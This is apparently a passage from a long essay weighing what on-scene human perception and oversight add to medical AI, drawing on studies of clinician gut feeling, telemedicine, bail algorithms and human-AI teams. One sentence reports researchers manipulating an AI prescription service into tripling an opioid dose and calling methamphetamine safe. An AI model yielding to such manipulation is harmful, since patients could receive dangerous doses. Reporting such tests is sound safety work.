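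The lab has since released a second version with 200 cases. Test-takers rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know". According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 points, and the best of 16 models scored 758. Many of the models gave wrong findings with full confidence.

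These points aren't directly comparable with the earlier percentages, because the new score depends on confidence as well as accuracy. The best model earned about 77 per cent as many points as the radiologists, who earned only half of the total. The cases are unusually difficult, so the result doesn't conflict with reports that chatbots read routine scans better than many doctors. Specialists seem to keep an advantage on rare and complicated cases, and they are better at knowing when they might be wrong.

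In a smaller test from October 2026, experts graded seven leading systems on 32 real patient cases and concluded that the models "stop reading an image at the first finding" (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026, *ClinEdge*). A model that stops after reporting an obvious fracture can miss a less obvious one on the same X-ray. Human radiologists make this mistake too, and their training warns them about it. The researchers picked cases that were likely to mislead a model, so their test can't show how often this happens in ordinary practice.

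Systems built only for radiology may do better than general ones. Axis Imaging News reports Harrison.ai's claim that its specialised model passed the short-case part of the examination that certifies British radiologists, and that every other model tested failed. The model drafts reports for a radiologist to review.

### Rooms, gauges and cracks

Tests outside medicine also show that models have broad knowledge but unreliable visual perception. Most of the published scores are for models from 2024 and 2025, so current models may well do better.

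VSI-Bench, which Li and others released in December 2024, tests spatial reasoning with questions about videos of real rooms, such as how far apart two objects are. People scored 79 per cent on a sample of the questions, and the best model at the time scored about 45 per cent. By November 2025, SenseNova-SI, a model trained on a large collection of spatial examples, had reached about 69 per cent. That same month, Ellis Brown and colleagues found that models could answer some of these questions without the video. For instance, a model can guess the height of a door because most doors are about the same height.

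*LabSafety Bench*, by Yujun Zhou and colleagues, tests knowledge of laboratory hazards. In an early version from 2024, GPT-4o beat the human participants on multiple-choice questions. A later version added 404 realistic laboratory situations and asked the models to identify the hazards, and none scored above 70 per cent. Because those situations are written descriptions, the test measures the learning gap much better than it measures perception. For example, a model that reads about an open bottle of solvent beside a lit burner has to work out why that is dangerous, but it does not have to notice the bottle.

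Reading a pressure gauge takes good eyesight but little knowledge, and people do it almost without effort. Fenfen Lin and colleagues found in *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) that even the strongest models of the time often failed at it. They could read the numbers on a dial but still misjudge where the needle pointed. As with AI co-clinician's confusion about the navel, the models recognised what was in the picture but got its exact position wrong. In a chemical plant, a small error in the needle's position could make a dangerous pressure look normal.

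Human inspectors are less reliable at finding cracks in structures than one might expect. In a 2001 study for the US Federal Highway Administration, 49 inspectors examined real bridges, and the researchers concluded that detailed visual inspection alone was unlikely to find many of the defects it was meant to find. An AI system could therefore miss many cracks and still improve on current practice, as long as it caught the ones that inspectors catch.

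A model that examines photographs also needs the right photograph. If someone files a picture of an undamaged beam under the cracked beam's number, the model faces a mismatch that an inspector standing under the beam would not. Ahmed and colleagues found this kind of mismatch the hardest to remove through training.

On the Interstate 40 bridge, by contrast, images from 2016 showed the fracture, but nobody acted on them. A system that flagged it then could have given the transport department almost five years' warning, even if it was worse than an inspector at most other parts of the job.

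## How much decisive evidence only a person on the scene can get

Images of the Interstate 40 fracture existed for years, so somebody at a desk could have found it. Nobody had filmed the feverish child, so the doctor had to walk in to learn that she looked unwell. The value of that visit depends on how much a child's appearance should change an estimate of her risk, and on how often that change would lead to a different decision.

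### What a doctor's unease is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a sign points to an illness. It is the probability of the sign in people with the illness divided by its probability in people without it. A sign with a ratio of 1 is equally common in both groups, so it is useless for telling them apart. To update a risk, one converts it into odds (the chance of illness divided by the chance of no illness), multiplies the odds by the ratio, and converts the result back into a probability.

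*Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) reported the ratio for an unusual sign, the doctor's own unease. Doctors in Flanders filled in a form for each of 3,890 children with an acute illness. They recorded whether the history and examination suggested something serious and, separately, whether they felt that something was wrong, even if they were unsure why. The researchers then used hospital records to find out which children had a serious infection.

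The doctors' clinical impression was that 3,369 of the children were not seriously ill. Based on her chart, the feverish child would be in this group.

| | Serious infection | No serious infection |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor uneasy or unsure | 2 | 44 |
| Doctor not uneasy | 4 | 3,319 |

The calculation for a child in this group runs as follows.

1. Doctors were uneasy about 2 of the 6 seriously ill children, or 33 per cent.
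2. They were uneasy about 44 of the 3,363 others, or 1.3 per cent.
3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 25.5.
4. Before anyone considers the unease, the odds of a serious infection are 6 to 3,363, or about 0.0018. That is a risk of 0.2 per cent.
5. Multiplying 0.0018 by 25.5 gives odds of about 0.045, which is a risk of 4.4 per cent.

The child is still very probably fine, but a 1 in 23 risk justifies a second look, while a 1 in 560 risk may not.

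A language model can do the same multiplication. If a nurse types that the doctor is uneasy about this child and can't say why, the model can raise its estimate from 0.2 to 4.4 per cent without seeing the child. If nobody looked at the child, or the doctor kept the feeling to herself, the model has no reason to go above 0.2 per cent, however well it reasons.

A doctor's unease is much more informative than its absence. Four of the six seriously ill children caused the doctor no unease, so its absence lowers the risk only from 0.2 to about 0.1 per cent.

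These figures rest on only six children with serious infections. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 7.9 to 82, so when a doctor felt uneasy, the child's chance of having a serious infection could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13 per cent. Doctors also did not always act on their unease. Of the 21 children in the whole study who had a serious infection, doctors did not refer nine at the first visit, although they had felt uneasy about four of those nine.

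### What the unease consisted of

The Flemish data suggest that much of the unease doctors couldn't explain had ordinary causes. When parents thought this illness was different from earlier ones, the odds that the doctor felt uneasy were about 36 times higher. Drowsiness, changed breathing and a child who would not laugh also made unease more likely, and a parent could report most of this in a typed message.

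The features on the form explained only about a third of the variation in doctors' unease. The rest could be skill that nobody has put into words, or noise. Experience didn't seem to make this unease a better guide, since senior doctors reported it less often than junior ones and were no more accurate when they did.

In a larger English study, clinicians' unease was much less informative. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018) covers 8,394 children who saw a family doctor or nurse about a cough and respiratory infection. Of the children the clinicians felt uneasy about, 1.8 per cent were admitted to hospital with a respiratory infection within 30 days, compared with 0.7 per cent of the rest. Those figures give a likelihood ratio of only about 1.9.

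Even that small effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for other recorded facts, such as wheezing and recession, in which the skin pulls in around the ribs with each breath. This suggests that a model given a careful list of signs would lose little if the list left out the clinician's unease. But somebody still had to listen to the chest and watch it move, so the result doesn't show that a model could do without a person or sensor in the room.

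Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from what counted as unease. The English clinicians reported it for 20 per cent of the children, and the Flemish doctors for about 3 per cent. If clinicians feel uneasy about one healthy child in five, the ratio for unease cannot be above 5, even if they feel uneasy about every sick child. However, the English researchers also looked at children whose illness seemed mild but whose clinician was uneasy, which is close to the Flemish definition. They again found no clear link with admission, though their estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

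*Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, a study of children with fever, likewise found that unease had limited value, especially when it came from junior doctors. It found the doctor's sense that the child had a minor illness more useful.

Acting on unease can also cause harm. The English clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 82 per cent of the children they felt uneasy about and to 26 per cent of the others. If most of those children would have recovered without antibiotics, many of the prescriptions count towards *n*, the harm that overseers add.

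### Experts on a video call

Doctors who work by video have the training that a model lacks and can see and hear the patient, but can't touch or smell anything. Comparing their diagnoses with those made in person gives a rough idea of what being in the room adds.

The COVID-19 pandemic allowed this comparison on a large scale. *Assessment of Clinician Diagnostic Concordance With Video Telemedicine* (Demaerschalk, Pines and colleagues, 2022) covered 2,393 patients who had a video consultation at the Mayo Clinic about a new problem between March and June 2020, then an in-person visit in the same department within 90 days. Reviewers judged that the two diagnoses matched in 86.9 per cent of cases. Agreement varied widely by type of problem.

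| Type of problem or clinic | Diagnoses that matched |
|---|---|
| Cancers and other growths | 96.8% |
| Psychiatry and psychology | 96.0% |
| All specialist clinics | 88.4% |
| Primary care | 81.3% |
| Ear, nose and throat clinics | 77.3% |
| Diseases of the ear | 64.7% |

Agreement was lower when the final diagnosis depended on a physical examination, a tissue sample or neurological tests. The patients were at home with no instruments connected to the call, so the doctors could not look into their ears. Doing that remotely requires a small camera in the ear canal, which a nurse or even a relative might be able to hold.

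Factors other than the doctor's presence may explain some of the other 13 per cent of diagnoses. The in-person visit typically came four weeks later, often with blood tests or scans that the video doctor did not have. Two doctors who both examine a patient also sometimes disagree. Demaerschalk and colleagues cite an earlier study by Ohta and colleagues in which the figure was 75 per cent for video consultations and 81 per cent for face-to-face ones, a difference of only six points.

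Other features of the study could have raised or lowered the figure. Only about a third of the eligible patients with new problems came back in person, and those with simple problems were probably less likely to return, so agreement among all patients may have been higher. But the second doctor could read the first one's diagnosis in the record, and some patients had already had extensive tests elsewhere, both of which may have raised agreement.

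Of the 313 patients whose diagnoses did not match, reviewers thought the mismatch could have led to illness or injury in 166. They recorded actual harm in 36, or 1.5 per cent of everyone in the study. Three patients died after a mismatch that reviewers thought could have been fatal. The researchers thought an initial visit in person might have prevented some of the harm in primary care, but they did not see the same pattern in specialist clinics.

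Later studies have produced a similarly wide range:

- In *Diagnostic Concordance of Telemedicine as Compared With Face-to-Face Care*, 104 patients in rural India had both kinds of consultation, in random order. The diagnoses matched for 74 per cent of them and the treatments for 80 per cent, so some of the disagreements about diagnosis made no difference to what the patient received.
- *Agreement Between Video-Based and In-Person Assessment in Patients with Knee Pain* reports the same diagnosis for 43 of 45 patients. The video assessments took about nine minutes longer on average.
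- *Feasibility, Diagnostic Accuracy, and Satisfaction of an Acute Pediatric Video Interconsultation Model*, which covers acutely ill children in rural Catalonia, reports agreement in 129 of 165 cases, or 78 per cent. A "match" meant only that both diagnoses fell into the same one of eight broad groups, such as respiratory or skin problems.

The knee result is surprising, because doctors usually examine a painful joint by hand. Demaerschalk and colleagues cite a study from 2000 in which a cheap video link gave only 40 per cent agreement on rheumatological complaints. Better video may explain part of the improvement. Patients can also replace some of the hands-on examination by following instructions to bend the knee, squat and point to the painful spot.

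The Catalan figures are the closest to the feverish child's case, and they are the least reassuring. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was only 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Another measure, which works better when most cases fall into one category, gave 0.67. Small children can't describe their symptoms or follow instructions the way an adult with a bad knee can.

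All these doctors could see their patients. A language model with only a chart can't see, hear or touch the patient, so its disadvantage could be larger than the telemedicine figures suggest.

### How often the examination decides

Hampton, Harrison and colleagues (1975), in *Relative Contributions of History-taking, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation to Diagnosis*, asked hospital physicians to write down their diagnosis of each new outpatient after reading the family doctor's letter, again after hearing the patient's history, and again after the examination. Two months later, the researchers compared these diagnoses with the one the clinic had settled on.

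The letter and the history were enough to diagnose 66 of the 80 patients. The examination helped diagnose seven, and laboratory tests helped diagnose another seven. All six patients whose diagnosis changed after the examination had heart or circulation problems, such as a narrowed valve.

In other studies of this kind, the examination also accounted for a fairly small share of diagnoses. Sandler (1979), in *Costs of unnecessary tests*, found that the history decided 56 per cent of diagnoses among 630 outpatients and the examination 17 per cent. In an Indian study, *A study on relative contributions of the history, physical examination and investigations* (2000), the history led to about 79 per cent of diagnoses. *Clinical Skill*, a later article on bedside medicine, gives the study's figure for the examination as 8 per cent.

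Hampton's method overstates how much the history achieved on its own, so the results give less reason to think that a model with a good history could manage almost without an examination. For more than 30 of the 80 patients, the final diagnosis was already in the letter from the family doctor, who may well have examined them. The hospital physicians also took the history face to face, so they could notice a tremor or shortness of breath while the patient talked.

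The researchers had left out another 40 patients because their family doctors had already diagnosed high blood pressure from a physical sign. With them included, the examination would account for 47 of 120 diagnoses, or 39 per cent. High blood pressure is a special case, since a cuff measures it and a model can use the number. But the calculation shows how much the result depends on which patients are in the sample and whose examinations count.

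Hampton and colleagues warned against applying their findings to emergencies, where they thought physical signs might matter most. *Medical history taking and clinical examination in emergency and intensive care medicine* makes the same point about patients who can't communicate, or whose lives are in danger while the doctor is still asking questions. If a patient is unconscious and nobody knows them, the doctor can't get a history.

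The history can also fail in patients who have no trouble talking. *Effect of Supervised Students' Involvement on Diagnostic Accuracy in Hospitalized Medical Patients* describes research by Leuppi and colleagues on 243 people with chest symptoms. The diagnosis after the history was correct in only 41 per cent of cases, and the physical examination did not make it more accurate. Those patients needed tests, and a model could read the results as easily as a doctor can.

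### Swapping doctors' decisions

None of these studies shows whether experts know something about a case that is missing from the data an algorithm receives. Comparing the accuracy of experts and algorithms doesn't show this either, because an expert can have extra information and still make worse decisions overall by using it badly.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test that separates the two questions. Suppose two patients come to an emergency department with bleeding in the gut, and the algorithm has identical data on both. A doctor admits the first, who turns out to need urgent treatment, and sends home the second, who stays well. Both decisions were right, so if the researchers swap them on paper, both become wrong.

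The result for one pair could be luck. But if the doctors knew nothing beyond the recorded data, they would have been just as likely to make the two decisions the other way round, so across many pairs, swapping them should improve accuracy about as often as it reduces it. If swaps nearly always reduce accuracy, the doctors must have been responding to something relevant that the data left out.

Let *X* be the recorded data, *Ŷ* the doctor's decision and *Y* the outcome. The test checks whether *Y* and *Ŷ* are independent once *X* is known. It doesn't require modelling how doctors think or choosing an algorithm to compare them with.

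Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with gut bleeding at three American hospitals. The recorded data were the nine facts used to calculate the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk. These include pulse, blood pressure, haemoglobin and whether the patient had fainted. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient later needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as correct if the patient neither died nor had to return to hospital in that time.

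They found 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts. In 956 pairs, swapping the decisions did not change accuracy, because the two patients had either the same decision or the same outcome. In the other 44 pairs, the swap reduced accuracy 42 times and improved it twice. If each of those 44 results were a coin toss, a split at least this favourable to the doctors would occur less than once in ten billion tries.

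The doctors were nevertheless less accurate than the score. They admitted 86 per cent of patients when only about 42 per cent needed it, and 55 per cent of their decisions were correct. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 7 would have been right 79 per cent of the time, but it would have sent home about a quarter of the patients who needed care. The doctors sent home only about 1 per cent of them. A more cautious rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 would have missed 2 per cent and been right 60 per cent of the time.

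This result matters for the JAMA essay's argument because it shows that doctors can have information that would improve an algorithm even when the algorithm is more accurate than they are. The best arrangement might be to add the doctors' observations to the algorithm's data without letting the doctors overrule it at will.

However, the test shows only that the doctors knew more than the nine facts in the score. Blood thinners, for example, make bleeding worse and aren't in the score, but they may well be in the chart. A language model that read the whole chart might have the same information as the doctors. Being admitted may also have made a patient more likely to have a procedure, which would make the doctors' decisions look better informed than they were. The researchers think this problem is limited, because a different specialist usually decided on the procedure.

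A version of the test could measure the value of on-scene evidence. Few patients have identical charts, but Alur and colleagues note that an algorithm's prediction can stand in for the recorded data. A hospital could therefore pair patients whose full records led a language model to predict the same risk, then swap the examining doctors' decisions within each pair. If accuracy fell, the doctors would know something that the model's prediction had not captured from the record. The hospital could repeat the test with doctors who had read only the chart to find out whether that knowledge came from the bedside.

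### What is lost when people describe a case

Even if someone on the scene notices the decisive fact, it can be lost when they put it into words. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026), the Oxford study that Wachter cited against the JAMA essay, is the best-known attempt to measure this loss. In the study, 1,298 people in the UK read medical scenarios and were asked what might be wrong and where they should seek help. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

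When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5 per cent of cases, no better than the control group.

Poor descriptions caused only part of that drop. Many people left out important details at the start, but the models still mentioned a relevant condition in most of the conversations, and people often failed to include it in their final answers. That failure is unrelated to what the model could perceive, and a doctor checking the model's answer would not necessarily prevent it.

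Emanuel and Baker-Butler fairly object that the illnesses were not the participants' own, so the study may overestimate how much real patients leave out about their pain.

The study could also understate the loss for other kinds of facts, because its participants started with a written account in which a doctor had already picked out the important symptoms. The father of a limp toddler would have to notice the limpness himself, a step the study did not measure.

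### When being there misleads

In several professions, researchers have found that what an expert perceives at the scene adds little to their judgement or makes it worse, although the case for sending them there assumes that it helps.

Courts often prefer live witnesses partly because judges and juries can watch how they behave. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of experiments in which more than 24,000 people tried to tell lies from truths. They were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They labelled 47 per cent of the lies and 39 per cent of the truths as lies, so a judgement of "lying" had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. If a witness was equally likely to be lying or honest, that judgement would raise the chance of a lie from 50 to about 55 per cent. People were also better at detecting lies they could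 hear than lies they could only see, which suggests that a lawyer who reads the transcript loses less than one might think.

Meeting a person can even make a good prediction worse. In Dana, Dawes and Peterson's *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (2013), students predicted other students' grades more accurately from past grades alone than when they had also interviewed the person. In some interviews, the person secretly chose answers by a random rule. The interviewers did not notice, and felt they had got to know the person at least as well as interviewers who got real answers did. This fits Grove's finding that clinicians did relatively worse when they had interview evidence.

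Bail hearings are a closer comparison with medicine, because the decisions are real and the stakes are high. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on the records of people arrested in New York City to predict who would fail to return to court if released. They estimated that using it could cut such failures by up to about 25 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to about 42 per cent without increasing failures. Nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers estimated this partly by comparing strict judges with lenient ones.

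They also built a model that predicted, from the recorded facts, whom a judge would release. Following its predictions would have produced better results than the judges' actual decisions did. The model left out whatever made a judge depart from his or her usual pattern, such as a bad mood or the defendant's appearance in court, so those influences must have made the decisions worse on average.

The emergency doctors and the judges both responded to things outside the recorded data, which were useful information for the doctors but mostly noise for the judges. An expert therefore shouldn't have the final say just because they take in more than the record contains.

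Bridge inspectors often miss visible defects or rate the same part differently. In the US highway agency's 2001 study, Moore, Phares and colleagues asked inspectors to rate parts of the same bridges on a scale from 0 to 9. Between them, the inspectors gave each part four or five different ratings on average. In closer inspections of welds, only about 4 per cent correctly reported the cracks. Inspectors who were comfortable with heights and with the access equipment tended to do better, so part of the difficulty was getting a good look. A drone avoids the difficulty with heights, but a person or a program must still examine the pictures.

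### When an observation should override the record

Meehl's broken leg is an example of a good reason to override a prediction. Suppose a formula gives a man a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema, or odds of 9 to 1. If a newly broken leg is 1,000 times rarer among people who go to the cinema than among those who stay at home, learning that he has just broken his leg reduces the odds to 0.009 to 1, and the chance to just under 1 per cent.

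Now suppose the observer notices only that the man looks tired, and that this is half as common among people who go as among people who don't. The odds fall to 4.5 to 1, so he still has an 82 per cent chance of going. An observer who cancels the man's ticket for that reason is treating a weak sign as if it were as decisive as a broken leg. If people often make this mistake, we would expect clinicians to see too many exceptions, as Dawes, Faust and Meehl found.

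Weak legs in a woman with fever and back pain are much more like a broken leg than a tired face as evidence, because a second examiner can check them and they change what the doctor should do next. A notch in a joist is similar. The doctor's unease about the child is somewhere in between, since a likelihood ratio of 25 is strong evidence but still leaves a serious infection unlikely.

Daniel Kahneman had studied errors of intuition, and Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose intuition seemed to work. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's impressions deserve trust only if the situation contains reliable cues to what will happen and the expert has had enough practice, with clear and prompt feedback, to learn those cues. They added that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether either condition holds.

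One of their examples is nurses in neonatal intensive care, who sometimes recognise an infection in a premature baby before a blood test detects it, and who soon find out whether they were right. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman adds that anaesthesiologists get good feedback because the effects of their actions appear quickly, while radiologists rarely learn whether a diagnosis was correct. This gives some reason to trust the anaesthesiologist who judged from his patient's face that she was only asleep.

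The conditions also help explain the failures. A bridge inspector who misses a crack may not hear about it for years. A judge learns when a released defendant fails to appear, but never which of the jailed defendants would have returned to court. People who try to spot liars often never find out who was lying, and there may be few reliable cues to learn.

Family doctors only partly meet the conditions. A sick child's appearance contains useful cues, but only about 1 in 185 of the Flemish children had a serious infection, so a doctor has few chances to learn what one looks like. Turnbull and colleagues point out that poor feedback produces poor intuition, which may be why experience did not make the Flemish doctors' unease more accurate. A hospital could give its doctors better feedback by telling them what happened to the children they had worried about. If it also recorded their worries,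 it could find out whether its doctors' unease has a likelihood ratio nearer to 2 or to 25.

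## Whether human oversight supplies the missing perception

A doctor's unease about a child can prevent a mistake only if the doctor has a say in the child's care or tells somebody who does. Advocates of oversight often overlook this when they argue that a doctor must approve the model's answer because the model cannot see the patient, without checking whether that doctor can.

Take the woman with fever and back pain. Let *E* be the fact that her legs are weak, *R* the note that doesn't mention them, and *M* the model's answer. The model produced *M* from *R* and its general knowledge, so for a reviewer who already interprets the note correctly:

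P(*E* | *R*, *M*) = P(*E* | *R*)

Once the reviewer has read the note, the model's answer adds no evidence about the woman's legs. It may usefully remind the reviewer that a spinal infection can cause weakness, but somebody still has to test her legs.

A hypothetical example shows how much it can matter whether a reviewer examines the patient. Suppose 40 of a model's 1,000 answers would cause harm, 30 because the record lacks the decisive fact and 10 because the model reasoned badly from facts in the record. A reviewer who has only the record corrects six of the 10 reasoning errors and none of the other 30, and changes 10 good answers into harmful ones, so the number of harmful answers rises from 40 to 44. If the same reviewer also examines the patients and finds the missing fact in half of the 30 cases, the number falls to 29.

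### Four ways to arrange oversight

Who examines the case, and when, determines which of the three gaps oversight can close.

| Arrangement | Evidence gap | Learning gap | Skill gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A remote reviewer reads the record and the model's answer | Stays open | Narrower, because the reviewer has handled similar cases | Stays open, except for images in the record |
| A reviewer watches live video | Closed for what the camera and microphone pick up | Narrower | Closed for looking and listening, but not for touch |
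| A professional examines the case, then sees the model's answer | Mostly closed | Narrower | Mostly closed |
| Someone examines the case and reports to the model, which judges | Closed for whatever that person notices and reports | Stays open | Mostly open |

A remote reviewer can catch mistakes that are visible on paper. *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that researchers manipulated an AI prescription service into tripling an opioid dose and labelling methamphetamine as safe. A pharmacist in another city could spot either error. The FDA's exemption for software whose reasons a doctor can review relies on this kind of check. The check fails when the model's answer is wrong but fits the record, as "kidney infection" fits the woman's note. A careful reviewer might phone the ward after noticing that the note doesn't mention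 her legs, but that call is a form of independent access, and the record alone would not have been enough.

If the reviewer has only the record, it is also less clear why the reviewer has to be human. *First, do NOHARM*, a medical safety study discussed below, tested teams in which one AI model revised another's advice.

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) makes a more general version of this point, showing mathematically that combining two judges' answers brings no gain when their errors are too strongly correlated. A fact missing from the record can mislead both judges at once, which raises the correlation. The same mathematics applies to two people, so a second opinion may add nothing if both physicians have the same habits, hospital and patients. The paper recommends giving the judges different sources of information, which for the woman with back pain would mean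 sending the reviewer to her bedside.

A reviewer on live video can check some things for herself. She can see the woman push herself up with her arms and ask her to try again without them. But she can't feel how hard the woman's legs push back, and she may miss something outside the frame. The Mayo Clinic comparison suggests that these limits would matter little for a psychiatric complaint and a great deal for an ear infection. Live video also occupies a professional for the whole consultation, so it saves less time than its supporters may hope.

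A doctor has the best chance of finding the weak legs if she examines the patient before reading the model's answer. If she has just read "kidney infection", she may see no reason to test them. If she also writes down her findings before she sees the answer, neither judgement has influenced the other, and any disagreement is more informative. This arrangement fails when she trusts a weak impression over a good prediction, as clinicians did when they saw too many "broken legs". It also takes about as long as an ordinary visit.

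In the remaining arrangement, a nurse tests the woman's legs and types in the result, and the model decides. Nurses already do something similar for doctors. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026) describes transport nurses who condense their observations of critically ill children into a short numerical summary. They don't diagnose the child or decide on the transfer, but they do decide how much uncertainty to convey. Too much certainty could lead doctors to accept a transfer too early, and too little could delay lifesaving care.

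A nurse who reports to a model would have to make the same choice, and could type "something is wrong, but I can't say what" if the software had a place for it. Relying on the nurse's reports fails when the nurse doesn't notice the decisive sign or describes it badly. It also leaves nobody to catch the model's mistake when it draws a bad conclusion from an accurate report, unless the nurse has the authority to refuse that conclusion.

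A hospital could use Alur and colleagues' swapping test to find out which of these arrangements involve people who know something the model's predictions don't reflect.

### One hundred conversations at Beth Israel

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), physicians supervised Google's AMIE as it questioned real patients, in an arrangement between a remote review and a live video consultation. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults typed to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Beth Israel Deaconess clinic in Boston. One of seven internal medicine physicians followed each conversation live over a video call in which the patient shared the screen.

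The supervisors had instructions to interrupt in any of four situations:

1. Someone seemed at immediate risk of harm.
2. The conversation caused the patient significant distress.
3. The supervisor saw potential for clinical harm.
4. The patient asked to stop.

None of these occurred, but on three occasions a supervisor spoke to the patient during or just after the conversation. One supervisor asked about symptoms that could have meant an emergency but turned out not to. Another explained when to seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE, which had said that a past operation was still to come.

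These three remarks are the study's most direct evidence of what a live supervisor adds, and none of them depended on physical perception. The supervisors only had to read the conversation and ask questions, so a better AI might have done the same.

The absence of stops is encouraging, but a sample of this size could contain none even if the true rate were as high as about 3 in 100. Clinic staff had already judged that none of the patients needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints. The study had no unsupervised group, so it can't show whether supervision reduced harm.

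Afterwards, 98 of the patients saw a doctor or nurse practitioner, in person or remotely. These clinicians were supposed to receive AMIE's transcript and list of possible diagnoses in advance, and they could examine at least some of the patients, so they had more evidence than AMIE. Even so, AMIE's diagnoses and plans were about as good as theirs overall, although the clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

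In *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, two of the Google researchers, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), suggest that this is because AMIE could not read the patient's record, examine the patient or see how the patient looked. They add that the clinicians had experience of working in that clinic. The study can't separate these explanations, and some of what clinicians learn by working in a clinic, such as which tests it can arrange quickly, has nothing to do with perception.

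The study also shows how oversight can fail for mundane reasons. In 16 of the 60 surveys returned, clinicians said they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment. Two other patients had to leave the study because they raised a pregnancy or mental health concern. In both cases, the chart gave a different reason for the visit, so a remote reviewer who relied on it would have considered the wrong problem.

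### Whether people and AI do better together

An overseer with good evidence still has to combine it well with the model's answer. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) brought together 106 experiments on hybrids, in which a human and an AI system reach a judgement together. They asked whether hybrids beat people working alone (augmentation) and whether they beat both people alone and AI alone (synergy).

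*AutoAnalysis* (2026) updated the analysis in October 2026. The figures below are differences in average performance, in standard deviations. A positive figure means the hybrids did better.

| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Hybrid against whichever was better alone, people or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI therefore usually improves human work, but the combination may do no better than AI alone. The apparent decline since 2024 could be chance, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the new figure runs from −0.52 to −0.18. Results also varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular hospital.

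Much of the variation in the earlier analysis depended on whether the human or the AI performed better alone. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), human-AI combinations beat the better partner by 0.46 when the human was better, but fell short of it by 0.54 when the AI was better. This fits the JAMA essay's claim that human correction will make a consistently superior AI worse. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which AI alone was 73 per cent accurate, people alone 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. The AI's help raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but they rejected enough of its correct answers to leave the combined score 4 points below the AI's own.

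Averages like these are only indirect evidence about bedside oversight, because they don't isolate cases in which the person had examined something that the AI could not. The same is true of trials in which doctors and a model work from written cases. In the best-known one, by Goh and colleagues, physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The physicians had the same cases as the model but mostly failed to benefit from its answers.

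In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), physicians answered written medical consultations, some of them with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The help modestly improved their answers, but the assisted physicians still did worse than leading models alone. When they used the assistant, they exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it, and they left many of its sound recommendations out of their answers. If they had included every recommendation it made, their answers would have scored higher than both the ones they gave and the assistant's own.

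Physicians and models can make different mistakes even when they read the same text, so combining their judgements could in principle be more accurate than relying on either alone. How the software presents its advice also matters. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, clinicians used a version of ChatGPT that compared their reasoning with its own and criticised both. Compared with clinicians using conventional resources, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 9.9 percentage points higher, and those who gave their own opinion first scored 6.8 points higher.

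The difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, so the trial doesn't support the idea that professionals should always commit to a judgement before they see the model's answer. But it is a weak test of that idea for bedside work, because clinicians given a written case can't skip part of the examination when the AI suggests a diagnosis, as they might with a patient.

Radiologists can have information about the patient that an image-reading program lacks. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a lecture in which Pranav Rajpurkar, of Harvard Medical School, described an experiment with 227 radiologists. The AI separated healthy from diseased patients on chest X-rays better than 78 per cent of the radiologists did. Yet the radiologists were no more accurate on average with its help, because they gave its output too little weight, which Rajpurkar's team calls automation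 neglect.

Rajpurkar and the economist Nikhil Agarwal also varied whether radiologists saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use, and found that seeing it improved their accuracy. This supports the practitioners' view that extra evidence makes a human's judgement more valuable, but the experiment also shows that the same human may combine that evidence badly with a machine's prediction.

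Rajpurkar proposes dividing the work instead. The AI would read the X-rays it is confident about, and clinicians would handle the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they were unsure. This could avoid many bad corrections. However, a program may be very confident because it has no sign that anything is missing, as when multimodal models described X-rays that nobody had sent. The AI's confidence is therefore a poor basis for deciding which patients someone needs to examine.

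Other reviews of hybrids in medicine are more positive. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* combined 23 studies and found that clinicians detected 66 per cent of cancers alone and 79 per cent with AI, with slightly fewer false alarms. The overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* argues that clinicians and AI together can outperform either alone, and cites evidence that radiologists read chest X-rays faster and with greater sensitivity when they start from an AI draft. But an improvement over unaided radiologists is augmentation, and to show synergy a study must also measure how the AI performs alone.

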